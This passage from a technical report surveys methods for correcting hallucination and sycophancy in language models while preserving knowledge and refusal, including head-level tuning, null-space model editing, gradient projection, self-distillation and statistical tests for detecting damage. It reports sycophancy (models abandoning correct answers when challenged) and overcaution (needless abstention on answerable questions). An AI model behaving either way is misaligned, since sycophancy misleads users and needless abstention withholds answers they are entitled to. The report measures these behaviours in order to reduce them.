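| Model and weights trained | Correct answers kept after a challenge | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (programming) | StrategyQA (reasoning) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-13B**, none | 18.9% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 64.2% | – |
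| All 13.0 billion | 84.1% | 25.3% | 18.3% | 60.9% | 0.0476 |
| 64 heads, 168 million (1.3%) | 86.7% | 35.5% | 20.7% | 65.3% | 0.0026 |
| **Mistral-7B**, none | 63.6% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 65.8% | – |
| All 7.24 billion | 78.5% | 32.5% | 20.1% | 8.2% | 0.1046 |
| 32 heads, 33.6 million (0.5%) | 84.7% | 43.8% | 36.0% | 66.7% | 0.0008 |

Pinpoint tuning corrects the behaviour at least as well and avoids nearly all of the damage. But the controls suggest that choosing the right heads accounts for only part of the benefit. When Chen and colleagues tuned 64 random heads in Llama-2-13B, they got about four fifths of the improvement from the selected heads, and the model kept 74.1% of its correct answers. They do not report general tests for the random heads. LoRA, applied without selecting heads, reached 79.7% and preserved mathematics and reasoning slightly better than pinpoint tuning.

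Changing few weights isn't enough either. In another control, they fine-tuned the whole model, discarded 98.7% of the changes at random, and multiplied the rest by about 78 to compensate. The resulting model had almost as few changed weights as one trained with pinpoint tuning, but its GSM8K accuracy was only 26.9%.

The type of component trained affected the model's knowledge. When the researchers also trained the feed-forward network with the largest effect, the model's accuracy before any challenge dropped from 47.0% to 43.6%. Feed-forward networks seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, which is one reason to try fine-tuning only attention. This may also help explain why CASAL lost some known facts, since it trains part of a feed-forward network.

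A later test gives more support to the selection. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy* applied pinpoint tuning to 32 of a model's 576 heads.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports a sycophancy score of 0.43 with the selected heads switched off, compared with 0.59 with 32 random heads switched off. After tuning, sycophantic answers fell from 24% to 3% in one test and from 26.6% to 19.0% in another, but the second fall was not statistically significant.

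These experiments concern sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer it has already given. The results may not apply when a model makes up a fact it never learned, because it then has no correct answer to preserve.

### Changing one fact while protecting others

A projection can protect particular facts, which freezing most of the weights doesn't do. The main use of projection so far is in model editing, which changes a stored fact by calculating a new weight matrix instead of training on many examples.

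Editing methods treat a matrix $W$ in a feed-forward network as a memory. A key $k$ represents a subject and relation, such as "the capital of Toledo District", and the matrix returns a value $v = Wk$ that represents the answer. To replace the answer with $v_1$, the method needs a change $D$ such that $(W + D)k_1 = v_1$. The smallest one is

$$D = \frac{r\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}, \qquad r = v_1 - Wk_1$$

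As with the last-layer penalty described earlier, this also changes the value for a similar key $k_0$, here by $r\,(k_1 \cdot k_0)/(k_1 \cdot k_1)$.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, prevent this for a chosen set of facts. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to protect, they require

$$D K_0 = 0$$

It follows that $(W + D)K_0 = WK_0$, so the matrix returns the same values as before for all of those keys. To satisfy the condition, they find the directions at right angles to every protected key. These are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalue zero. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ keeps the part of a key that lies in these directions and removes the rest. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any change of the form $DP$ leaves the protected values alone. For a single edit, the smallest such change is

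$$D = \frac{r\,(Pk_1)^\top}{k_1^\top P k_1}$$

In a two-dimensional example, let the key for "the capital of Belize" be $k_0 = (1, 0)$ and the key for "the capital of Toledo District" be $k_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$. The value is a single number, where 1 stands for Belmopan and −1 for Punta Gorda. The initial weights $W = (1, 1/3)$ give 1 for both questions. The second answer should be −1, so $r = -2$. The last row of the table shows a third, unprotected question with key $(0.8, -0.6)$.

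| | Before | Ordinary edit, $D = (-1.6, -1.2)$ | Projected edit, $D = (0, -3.33)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Toledo District | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Capital of Belize (protected) | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Unprotected question | 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.6 |

Both edits correct the Toledo answer, but the ordinary edit damages the Belize answer, which the projected edit leaves unchanged. The projected edit has to be larger because it can use only the second coordinate, and it changes the unprotected value by 2.0 instead of 0.56.

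The closer the new key lies to the protected ones, the larger the edit becomes. With $k_1 = (0.995, 0.1)$, the edit's length would be 20. If $k_1$ were a combination of protected keys, no exact edit would exist. Fang and colleagues therefore penalise the size of the edit, so a difficult edit may only partly succeed.

The guarantee is also approximate in practice. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Keys in Llama-3-8B have only 14,336 dimensions, so 100,000 facts could leave no direction completely free. The researchers treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero, which permits small changes to the protected values.

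### What happens after thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with fine-tuning and MEMIT, an earlier editing method, by making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The edits came from CounterFact, a test that replaces true facts with false ones. The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, for the original wording and for paraphrases, and how well it kept its answers about closely related facts.

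| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit does much better than the other methods, but its score on related facts still falls by more than 21 points. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only keys in $K_0$. The related facts may be missing from the Wikipedia sample, like the unprotected question in the example. On ZsRE, another test, the score for questions outside the scope of the edits did not fall (31.9% before and 32.6% after).

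Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, nearly reproduced the original results for edited and related facts. They could not reproduce the original scores for consistency and fluency, which measure the quality of longer generated text. AlphaEdit's advantage also varied across newer models. The software is written for a particular arrangement of layers, which some newer models do not have.

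They then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance remained stable up to 3,000, the largest number in the original study, but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and the model's refusal behaviour, probably because each new edit must also preserve the earlier ones, which leaves fewer free directions.

### Why correcting facts does not remove a kind of hallucination

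Success on CounterFact does not show that editing corrects real hallucinations. The test mostly involves replacing answers that the model had right, and it counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one. For example, an edit meant to replace "Belmopan" with "Punta Gorda" would count as a success if it left "Punta Gorda" with a probability of 6%, "Belmopan" with 5% and "Belize City" with 80%, even though the model would usually give the wrong answer "Belize City".

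HalluEditBench, a 2024 benchmark, uses questions that the tested model answers wrongly before editing. Its results show that editing methods can perform much worse on these questions than their scores on older tests suggest.

Even a perfect edit corrects only one fact. After the Toledo edit, a model that guesses the capitals of obscure districts will still guess the others. If the edit affects those guesses at all, it pushes them towards "Punta Gorda", which is wrong for every other district. A null-space constraint reduces this spread further, which helps protect known facts but also means the correction teaches the model nothing about when to abstain.

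There are also far too many possible errors to correct by editing. The entity collection that Yang and colleagues used for EntityQA contains 131,611 songs, films, cities and players that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't know, and AlphaEdit began to degrade after about 5,000 edits. Invented terms allow unlimited questions, with no true answer to insert. Editing is better suited to a few important errors with known corrections, such as a wrong dose in a medical assistant.

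### Protecting refusal during training

Projection can protect a behaviour as well as a list of facts. Refusal of harmful requests may need this protection because it depends partly on the same attention heads as false answers. In addition to the AdvBench losses described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues found that pushing Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from false answers raised its rate of harmful responses on StrongReject, another safety test, from 0.3% to 2.8% at a mild setting and to 66.5% at the strongest. Two published methods for improving truthfulness, ITI and TruthX, also weakened refusal.

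Their remedy begins by finding the heads that contribute to both behaviours. A sparse autoencoder separates the output of these heads into features, and the researchers discard those associated with hallucination. The remaining features span a refusal subspace. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, each training step replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$g^\perp = g - QQ^\top g$$

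Projecting the gradient away from the subspace spanned by the refusal features removes the part of the update that lies along those features. The more the desired correction overlaps with them, the less of it remains. If the gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with the subspace, the projected gradient keeps 80% of its length, and if the gradient lies entirely within the subspace, nothing remains.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the remedy by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions that need common sense. The table gives average accuracy on seven language and reasoning tasks, accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the rate of harmful responses on two safety tests.

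| Training | Seven tasks | TruthfulQA | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With the refusal subspace protected | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The protected model kept most of the improvement on the seven tasks and refused harmful requests as reliably as before training. The difference from LoRA was small in these runs, with roughly 3 harmful responses on AdvBench compared with LoRA's 14. It was much larger when the researchers made 10% of the training data harmful. LoRA then gave harmful responses to 55.2% of the AdvBench prompts, and the protected model to 4.0%. On the seven tasks, LoRA averaged 75.4% and the protected model 73.6%.

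The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its training also used 200 harmful prompts that the LoRA run lacked. More importantly, the training did not target hallucination. The experiment shows that a projection can protect refusal during ordinary fine-tuning, but it did not test a strong correction for false answers, where the two signals overlap. The method also needs a trained sparse autoencoder, which Mahmoud and colleagues say may limit its use at scale.

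### Preventing a shift towards hallucination

Preventative steering also acts on a direction, but it is meant to stop other training from causing hallucination. It comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. The traits the researchers studied included hallucination, sycophancy and malice.

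During fine-tuning, the developer adds the hallucination vector to the model's activations, then removes it before deployment. This pushes the model towards the very trait the developer wants to avoid, but it also means that the weights have less reason to move in that direction. Let $a$ be the activation along the vector and $s$ the added push, and suppose that the training answers are easiest to produce when the total is 2:

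$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + s - 2)^2$$

With no push, training moves $a$ from 0 to 2, and the trait remains in the finished model. With a push of $s = 2$, the loss is already zero at $a = 0$, so training does not change the weights along this direction. When the developer removes the push, the activation is still 0. A push of 3 would move $a$ to −1, which might make the model too cautious.

Anthropic reported that preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU, while subtracting a persona vector from a finished model could lower the score. But the CASAL results show that a stable MMLU score doesn't guarantee that a model has kept all its knowledge or still answers as readily.

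Treating hallucination as a single trait also makes the method imprecise. The same vector applies whether the model is inventing a term, misreading a document or guessing a capital, so the method can't target only one of these. It also does little for hallucinations the model already had, because it works by preventing a change during training. CASAL does address existing errors. Yang and colleagues also distinguish it from persona vectors because it trains the model towards a desired response instead of away from an unwanted trait.

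## Keeping the rest of the output distribution in place

Freezing layers and projecting gradients both limit how training can change the weights. A developer can instead let every weight change and penalise differences from the old model's outputs. If the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one everywhere except at the error, it doesn't matter which weights changed.

### The self-distillation loss

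This approach, called self-distillation, is how Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting in their fine-tuning experiment. A frozen earlier copy of the model, the teacher, reads the same training examples as the model in training, the student. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}\big(\pi^{\tau}_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi^{\tau}_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

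where the superscript $\tau$ means that both models divide their logits by a temperature before the softmax. With $\tau = 1$, the second term is the KL penalty from the start of this report, averaged over the tokens of the example answers. Kaplan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The lower temperature sharpens both distributions. Probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% become about 91%, 7%, 1% and 0.1%, so the most likely answers dominate the penalty. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, developers usually compute the KL penalty on answers that the model itself writes, and with the two distributions swapped.

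The best teacher was a copy of the model that had trained for one pass on known facts, enough to learn the short-answer format. When the teacher was the untouched original model, the student learned new facts more slowly and ended with the lowest accuracy on held-out known facts, possibly because matching the teacher hindered it from learning the format. Copies taken later in training were worse teachers than the one-pass copy because they had begun to forget. A correction that teaches the student to say "I don't know" could meet the same problem as with the original model, since a teacher that never says those words would pull the student away from them.

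### Restricting outputs compared with restricting weights

The known and unknown facts in the training set covered four relations, such as which country a place is in. The next table compares self-distillation with methods that restrict the weights, each at its best setting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to a weight more heavily the more that weight matters to old knowledge. EWC normally needs the old training data to estimate each weight's importance, so Kaplan and colleagues used a sample of the known facts instead.

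| Restriction | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Leaving out the unknown facts | 95.8% | – |

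Strengthening the weight penalties did not close the gap. A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on known facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

Training only the attention layers preserved the most knowledge because the model learned almost nothing new. Whichever part of the network was trained, accuracy on known facts generally fell as the model learned more new ones. Attention-only training could therefore suit a correction that adds no facts, such as abstention, which is consistent with the good results from tuning selected attention heads against sycophancy. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, however, training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one of the attention matrices. Self-distillation still worked in these larger models, with about 95% accuracy on known facts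 compared with 85% to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The protection also depends on how well the model knew a fact. For facts that SLiCK classifies as MaybeKnown, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 58% with self-distillation. For WeaklyKnown facts, accuracy fell from 15% to 17% at the start to 13% to 14% with both methods. Training on well-known facts alone reduced WeaklyKnown accuracy to 4% or 5%. A correction set of only well-known facts might therefore suppress answers that the model gives less reliably.

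### Results on ordinary instructions

To test a less artificial case, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. A second model found examples that contained facts and wrote questions about them. Of these questions, 229 were used to test held-out known facts. The table shows the AlpacaEval preference rate after four passes and factual accuracy after five.

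| Training | AlpacaEval | Held-out known facts | Change from the start of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

Both restrictions preserved facts better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the small differences mean little. Self-distillation and attention-only training differ by two questions out of 229. On AlpacaEval, three runs of the same untrained model scored 37.8%, 38.8% and 39.8%, so self-distillation's 1.8-point lead may be due to chance.

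Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 86.9% after three passes, then fell 7.4 points. Stopping at the peak would have preserved as many facts as either restriction did. But someone using only the AlpacaEval score to decide when to stop would have stopped at the fourth pass, when accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%.

### Interference between similar facts

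The earlier comparison covered only two kinds of invented place, and those with realistic names did more damage than those with random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues added two more kinds by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with random ones. Before training, they measured how similar each group's activations were to those of real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts from each group.

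| Invented places | Cosine similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one random token | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the loss was about 39 points for name-like places and 4 for random identifiers. This suggests that the model wasn't running out of room, because a million identifiers should then have displaced many old facts too. The losses changed little when the answers were invented countries or identifiers instead of real countries, staying at 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 for random identifiers.

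They explain this with a simplified memory in which each subject has a key $k$ and each answer an unembedding vector $u$. Learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece changes the score of an answer $y$ for Milan by

$$\delta_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\ k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's predictions for Bergadena. The last factor has the same role as the inner product $h_u \cdot h_o$ in the last-layer example earlier. If the keys are similar, Milan also moves towards Greece. Over many new facts, the disturbance grows with the sum of the squared overlaps, $S = \sum_j \rho_j^2$, and the model loses a fact when the disturbance exceeds that answer's lead over its nearest competitor.

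This formula matches the order of the four groups but, with the similarities in the table, not the comparison between small and large training sets. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give $S$ a value of at least 202,500, while $S$ can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but the damage was 4 points for the identifiers and 10.3 for the name-like places. The measured similarities may include a component that is common to all text and causes no interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as qualitative.

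Two further tests suggest that restricting outputs works better because it protects the balance between the likely answers. On the name-like places, an L2 penalty of comparable strength left the loss near 10 points, because it limits the size of a weight change regardless of which answers the change disturbs. Self-distillation worked almost as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, with a loss of about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, the loss was again about 10 points.

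This suggests checking for damage from a targeted penalty among facts similar to the target. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment added facts and did not penalise errors. A penalty should affect other prompts through the same overlap, but it pushes the model away from the old answer instead of towards a new one. The facts most at risk would then be those with a similar subject and the same answer as the penalised error, such as the capital of Belize in the Toledo example. Kaplan and colleagues found that the type of answer hardly mattered when adding facts, but it may matter much more for a penalty.

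### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning can preserve old behaviour without an explicit KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The GRPO runs had a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no explicit KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, GRPO improved the new skill while scores on six general tests stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with a clear drop in those scores, which was steepest when the model was trained on mathematics.

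They found that forgetting followed the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task's prompts. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. They also traced the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning updates to rounding in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that loses many small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance was the same. This is another reason to be cautious about the claim that BALTO is safer because it changed fewer of the stored parameter values.

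Reinforcement learning might stay closer to the old model than supervised training does. Suppose a user asks about an invented term, and 90% of the old model's responses describe it, 8% say the model doesn't know it and 2% ask what the user meant. If the reward accepts the last two, the closest policy that always earns it keeps their ratio, at 80% and 20%. Its divergence from the old model, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$, is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Supervised training on examples that all ask what the user meant would lead to a divergence of $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution with the smallest such divergence.

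In their experiments, the amount of forgetting depended mainly on whether training was on-policy, meaning that the current model writes the answers it trains on. On the chemistry questions, GRPO caused little forgetting, and so did a version that only reinforced right answers. Supervised fine-tuning caused more, as did a preference method whose wrong answers came from another model. Penalising errors therefore neither caused the forgetting nor prevented it.

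A month later, in *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reported the same advantage for on-policy training in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions and measured its average accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model lowered that average by 38.5 points, whereas GRPO raised it by 0.2. Training on instruction following lowered the average by 3.4 points with GRPO and by 27.8 with supervised fine-tuning.

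Chen and colleagues dispute part of the explanation. In their experiments, the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold. Removing the explicit KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning could come close to GRPO if the model wrote new answers before each pass and trained on the correct ones. Training only on answers from the initial model was not enough.

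These results concern learning a skill. On-policy training can still teach a model unwanted behaviour, such as abstaining when it knows the answer, if the reward favours it. TruthRL also used GRPO, an on-policy method, but its model lost some right answers because the reward encouraged it to abstain.

### On-policy training from example answers

A developer may have good example answers but no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training with a method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses "self-distillation" for any method whose teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. SDFT gives the teacher a different input. The teacher sees an example answer $c$ in its prompt, and the student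 sees only the question:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x, c)\big)$$

For the Toledo question, the teacher's prompt would include "Punta Gorda" as an example response. If the student begins to write "Belmopan", the teacher gives that token a low probability and "Punta Gorda" a high one, so training moves probability from the wrong answer to the right one. A plain penalty on "Belmopan" would have moved most of that probability to "Belize City".

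Shenfeld and colleagues got better results in practice when they swapped the two distributions in the KL divergence, with the student still writing the answers. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. The model trained with SDFT got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% for the one trained by supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, SDFT scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning 80%. Showing the teacher an example raised its success rate on tool use from 42% to 100%. The teacher's outputs diverged from the original model's by 0.68, about half the 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

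When the model was trained on three skills, SDFT was the only method tested that improved each skill without a significant loss on general tests, though some forgetting remains. It needed about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of supervised fine-tuning. It also depends on the model learning well from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, SDFT scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher at 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher at 14 billion.

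SDFT also has no fixed reference that protects the original model's behaviour. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, because using the frozen original model as the teacher worked less well. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the teacher as a mixture of this average and the behaviour in the example, so a stronger example moves the student further from its old behaviour. *iSDFT* (2026) calls the standard method a "maximum-plasticity choice" because it treats the teacher's whole distribution as the target.

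The method can even introduce a new unsupported statement. The teacher's prompt includes a text, so its answers may open with "Based on the text...", and the student sometimes learned to write this when its own prompt contained no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, a fix they call heuristic.

### Old errors and unprotected prompts

A KL penalty towards an old model preserves its errors along with its knowledge. Suppose that a developer trains on "Punta Gorda" as the answer to the Toledo question and adds the penalty on the same prompt, with $\tau = 1$. If the model can fit the loss perfectly, its final probabilities are

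$$\pi^*(v) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[v = \text{Punta Gorda}] + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{old}}(v)}{1+\lambda}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. With the invented probabilities used earlier, this gives:

| Answer | Old model | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punta Gorda (true) | 8% | 92% | 54% | 16% |
| Belmopan (false) | 70% | 6% | 35% | 64% |
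| Belize City (false) | 20% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Dangriga (false) | 2% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |

At $\lambda = 1$, greedy decoding gives the correct answer, but sampling gives a false one 46% of the time. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty largely cancels the correction. Restricting the penalty to the teacher's most likely tokens wouldn't help, because a confident error is one of those tokens.

One remedy is to compute the KL penalty only on prompts other than those that produce the error. Jones and colleagues did this in SynTra, using only ordinary reading-comprehension prompts. The penalty directly restrains the model only on the prompts used to compute it, much as a null-space constraint covers only the listed facts. It helps preserve behaviour on other prompts only if the model processes them similarly. In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the held-out facts involved the same four relations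 as the training facts, so the result does not show whether the same penalty would preserve the model's refusal of harmful requests or its use of supplied documents.

A developer who wants to protect those behaviours can add prompts that elicit them. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* points out that old training data may be unavailable for replay. A KL penalty doesn't need those data, because the old model can supply the target probabilities for any prompt. The prompts still need checking. If they include questions about the capitals of other obscure districts that the old model also gets wrong, the penalty will preserve those errors and stop the correction from spreading to them.

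## Measuring what the correction damaged

KL penalties, frozen layers and projections all leave some behaviour unprotected. To support a claim that a correction was targeted, the developer has to test the behaviour that should have stayed the same, on questions not used in training.

| Test | Damage or failure that the other tests can miss |
|---|---|
| Target mode on unseen topics | The model learned the training questions, not the general behaviour |
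| Other hallucination modes | One kind of error replaced another |
| Known facts close to the target | The penalty spread to similar questions |
| Known facts far from the target | The model forgot facts in general |
| Abstention on answerable questions | The model declines questions it could answer |
| Informativeness and length | Answers became vague or short |
| Unrelated skills | The model got worse at mathematics, programming or following instructions |
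| Safety | The model complies with more harmful requests |

The developer should report results for close and distant facts separately. After a correction to the Toledo question, the close facts would include the capitals of Belize and its other districts, and the distant ones might concern chemistry or football. An average over both would mostly reflect the distant facts, because there are far more of them.

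Errors should also be reported by type. Kim and colleagues recommend separate figures for confabulations, semantic illusions and expressed uncertainty because a single hallucination score hides the differences. For example, turning semantic illusions into abstentions lowers that score but suppresses answers the model can give.

### Right, wrong and declined

Most of these tests need three outcomes, because a model can lose a right answer either by giving a wrong one or by declining. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, also separates the questions a model should answer from those it should decline:

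| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Should decline | – | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

In the notation of *Know Your Limits* (2024), the rate of needless abstention is $N_3/(N_1+N_2+N_3)$, and the share of abstentions that are justified is $N_5/(N_3+N_5)$. A test that contains only questions that call for abstention can't detect blanket refusal. One test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) consists of 100 such questions, so a model that declines everything scores 100%. The paper's other test has 50 questions, some of them answerable. On that test, an instruction to abstain reduced hallucination to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable questions.

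Even counting correct, hallucinated and declined answers separately doesn't show how much knowledge a model has. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects acceptably, and interprets this as equal breadth of knowledge. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama must have declined about 31% and Gemma under 3%. Llama might have described some of those subjects correctly if it had answered, in which case it has more knowledge than Gemma.

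A second run that discourages abstention can settle this. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 short factual questions that the research institute Epoch AI runs on new models. When given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has therefore told models that the task is a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it retested, the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

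A developer can ask the model about the held-out known facts twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that tells it to guess. If the corrected model gives fewer right answers than before only under the ordinary prompt, it has become less willing to answer. If it gives fewer under both, it has probably lost facts. This test works only if the corrected model guesses when told to, so the developer should check that it rarely abstains under the guessing prompt.

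### What a stable MMLU score leaves out

MMLU offers four answers to each question, so it tests whether a model can recognise a fact rather than recall it. In the invented example of a penalty spreading from the Toledo question, the model began to name Belize City instead of Belmopan as the capital of Belize. A multiple-choice question that offered Belmopan, Managua, San Salvador and Tegucigalpa might not reveal the change, because Belize City is not among the options. Even if the model has lost a fact completely, it still has a one in four chance of guessing right.

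The usual MMLU set-up also doesn't let the model abstain, which is one reason CASAL could leave the score unchanged while the model answered fewer known questions correctly. MMLU covers 57 broad subjects, so it is unlikely to contain many facts close to those a narrow correction targets.

Comparisons between models point the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that general capability did not reliably predict factual reliability. The older Llama 3.1 405B did better on the paper's reliability measure than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is more capable overall. The paper compared different models rather than one model before and after training, so the result supports the point only indirectly.

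### How small a loss can a test detect?

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 65% accuracy on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the standard error is 0.40 points. If two models' scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.57 points. If the corrected model scores 0.3 points lower, the 95% interval therefore runs from a gain of about 0.8 points to a loss of about 1.4.

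Both models answer the same questions, though, so the developer can compare them question by question. Let $b$ be the share that only the original model gets right and $c$ the share that only the corrected model gets right. The loss is $b - c$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Questions on which the two models agree no longer add noise. Suppose the corrected model loses 371 right answers and gains 329. The loss is still 0.3 points, but the standard error is now 0.19. The interval is much narrower, from −0.07 to 0.67, but still includes zero. If only 2% of the answers had changed instead of 5%, the interval would have been 0.07 to 0.53, and the same loss would have been detectable.

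These formulas assume that the questions are independent. The original SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a correction that affects one of them may well affect the others. Haas and colleagues removed such near-duplicates when they cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. A developer who writes many similar questions about facts close to the target has the same problem, and should treat each group as a unit when calculating the error.

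Even a precise comparison of two models applies only to those two. Training again with a different random seed changes the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, the sampled answers, so it produces a different model with a different loss. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of $m$ runs has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes 25 runs. Jackson and colleagues justify scoring each model once by noting that ten repetitions of the test gave almost the same result, but they did not repeat the training.

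Each run also needs a matched control, trained with the same settings and amount of data but without the targeted penalty or examples. Otherwise the developer can't distinguish damage caused by the correction from damage that any further training would cause. The HypoTermInstruct experiments used 100 such pairs per model and found a median MMLU loss of about 0.3%, which a single pair could not have established.

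A non-significant difference is not evidence that nothing was lost, since a small enough test will find no significant difference in anything. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ before training and accepts the correction only if the data rule out a larger loss:

$$(b - c) + 1.645\,\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} < \varepsilon$$

The left side is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. Statisticians call this one-sided test a non-inferiority test. A full equivalence test would also rule out a large gain. In the MMLU example, the limit is 0.61 points, so this pair of models passes with a tolerance of 1 point, but the result is inconclusive with a tolerance of 0.5.

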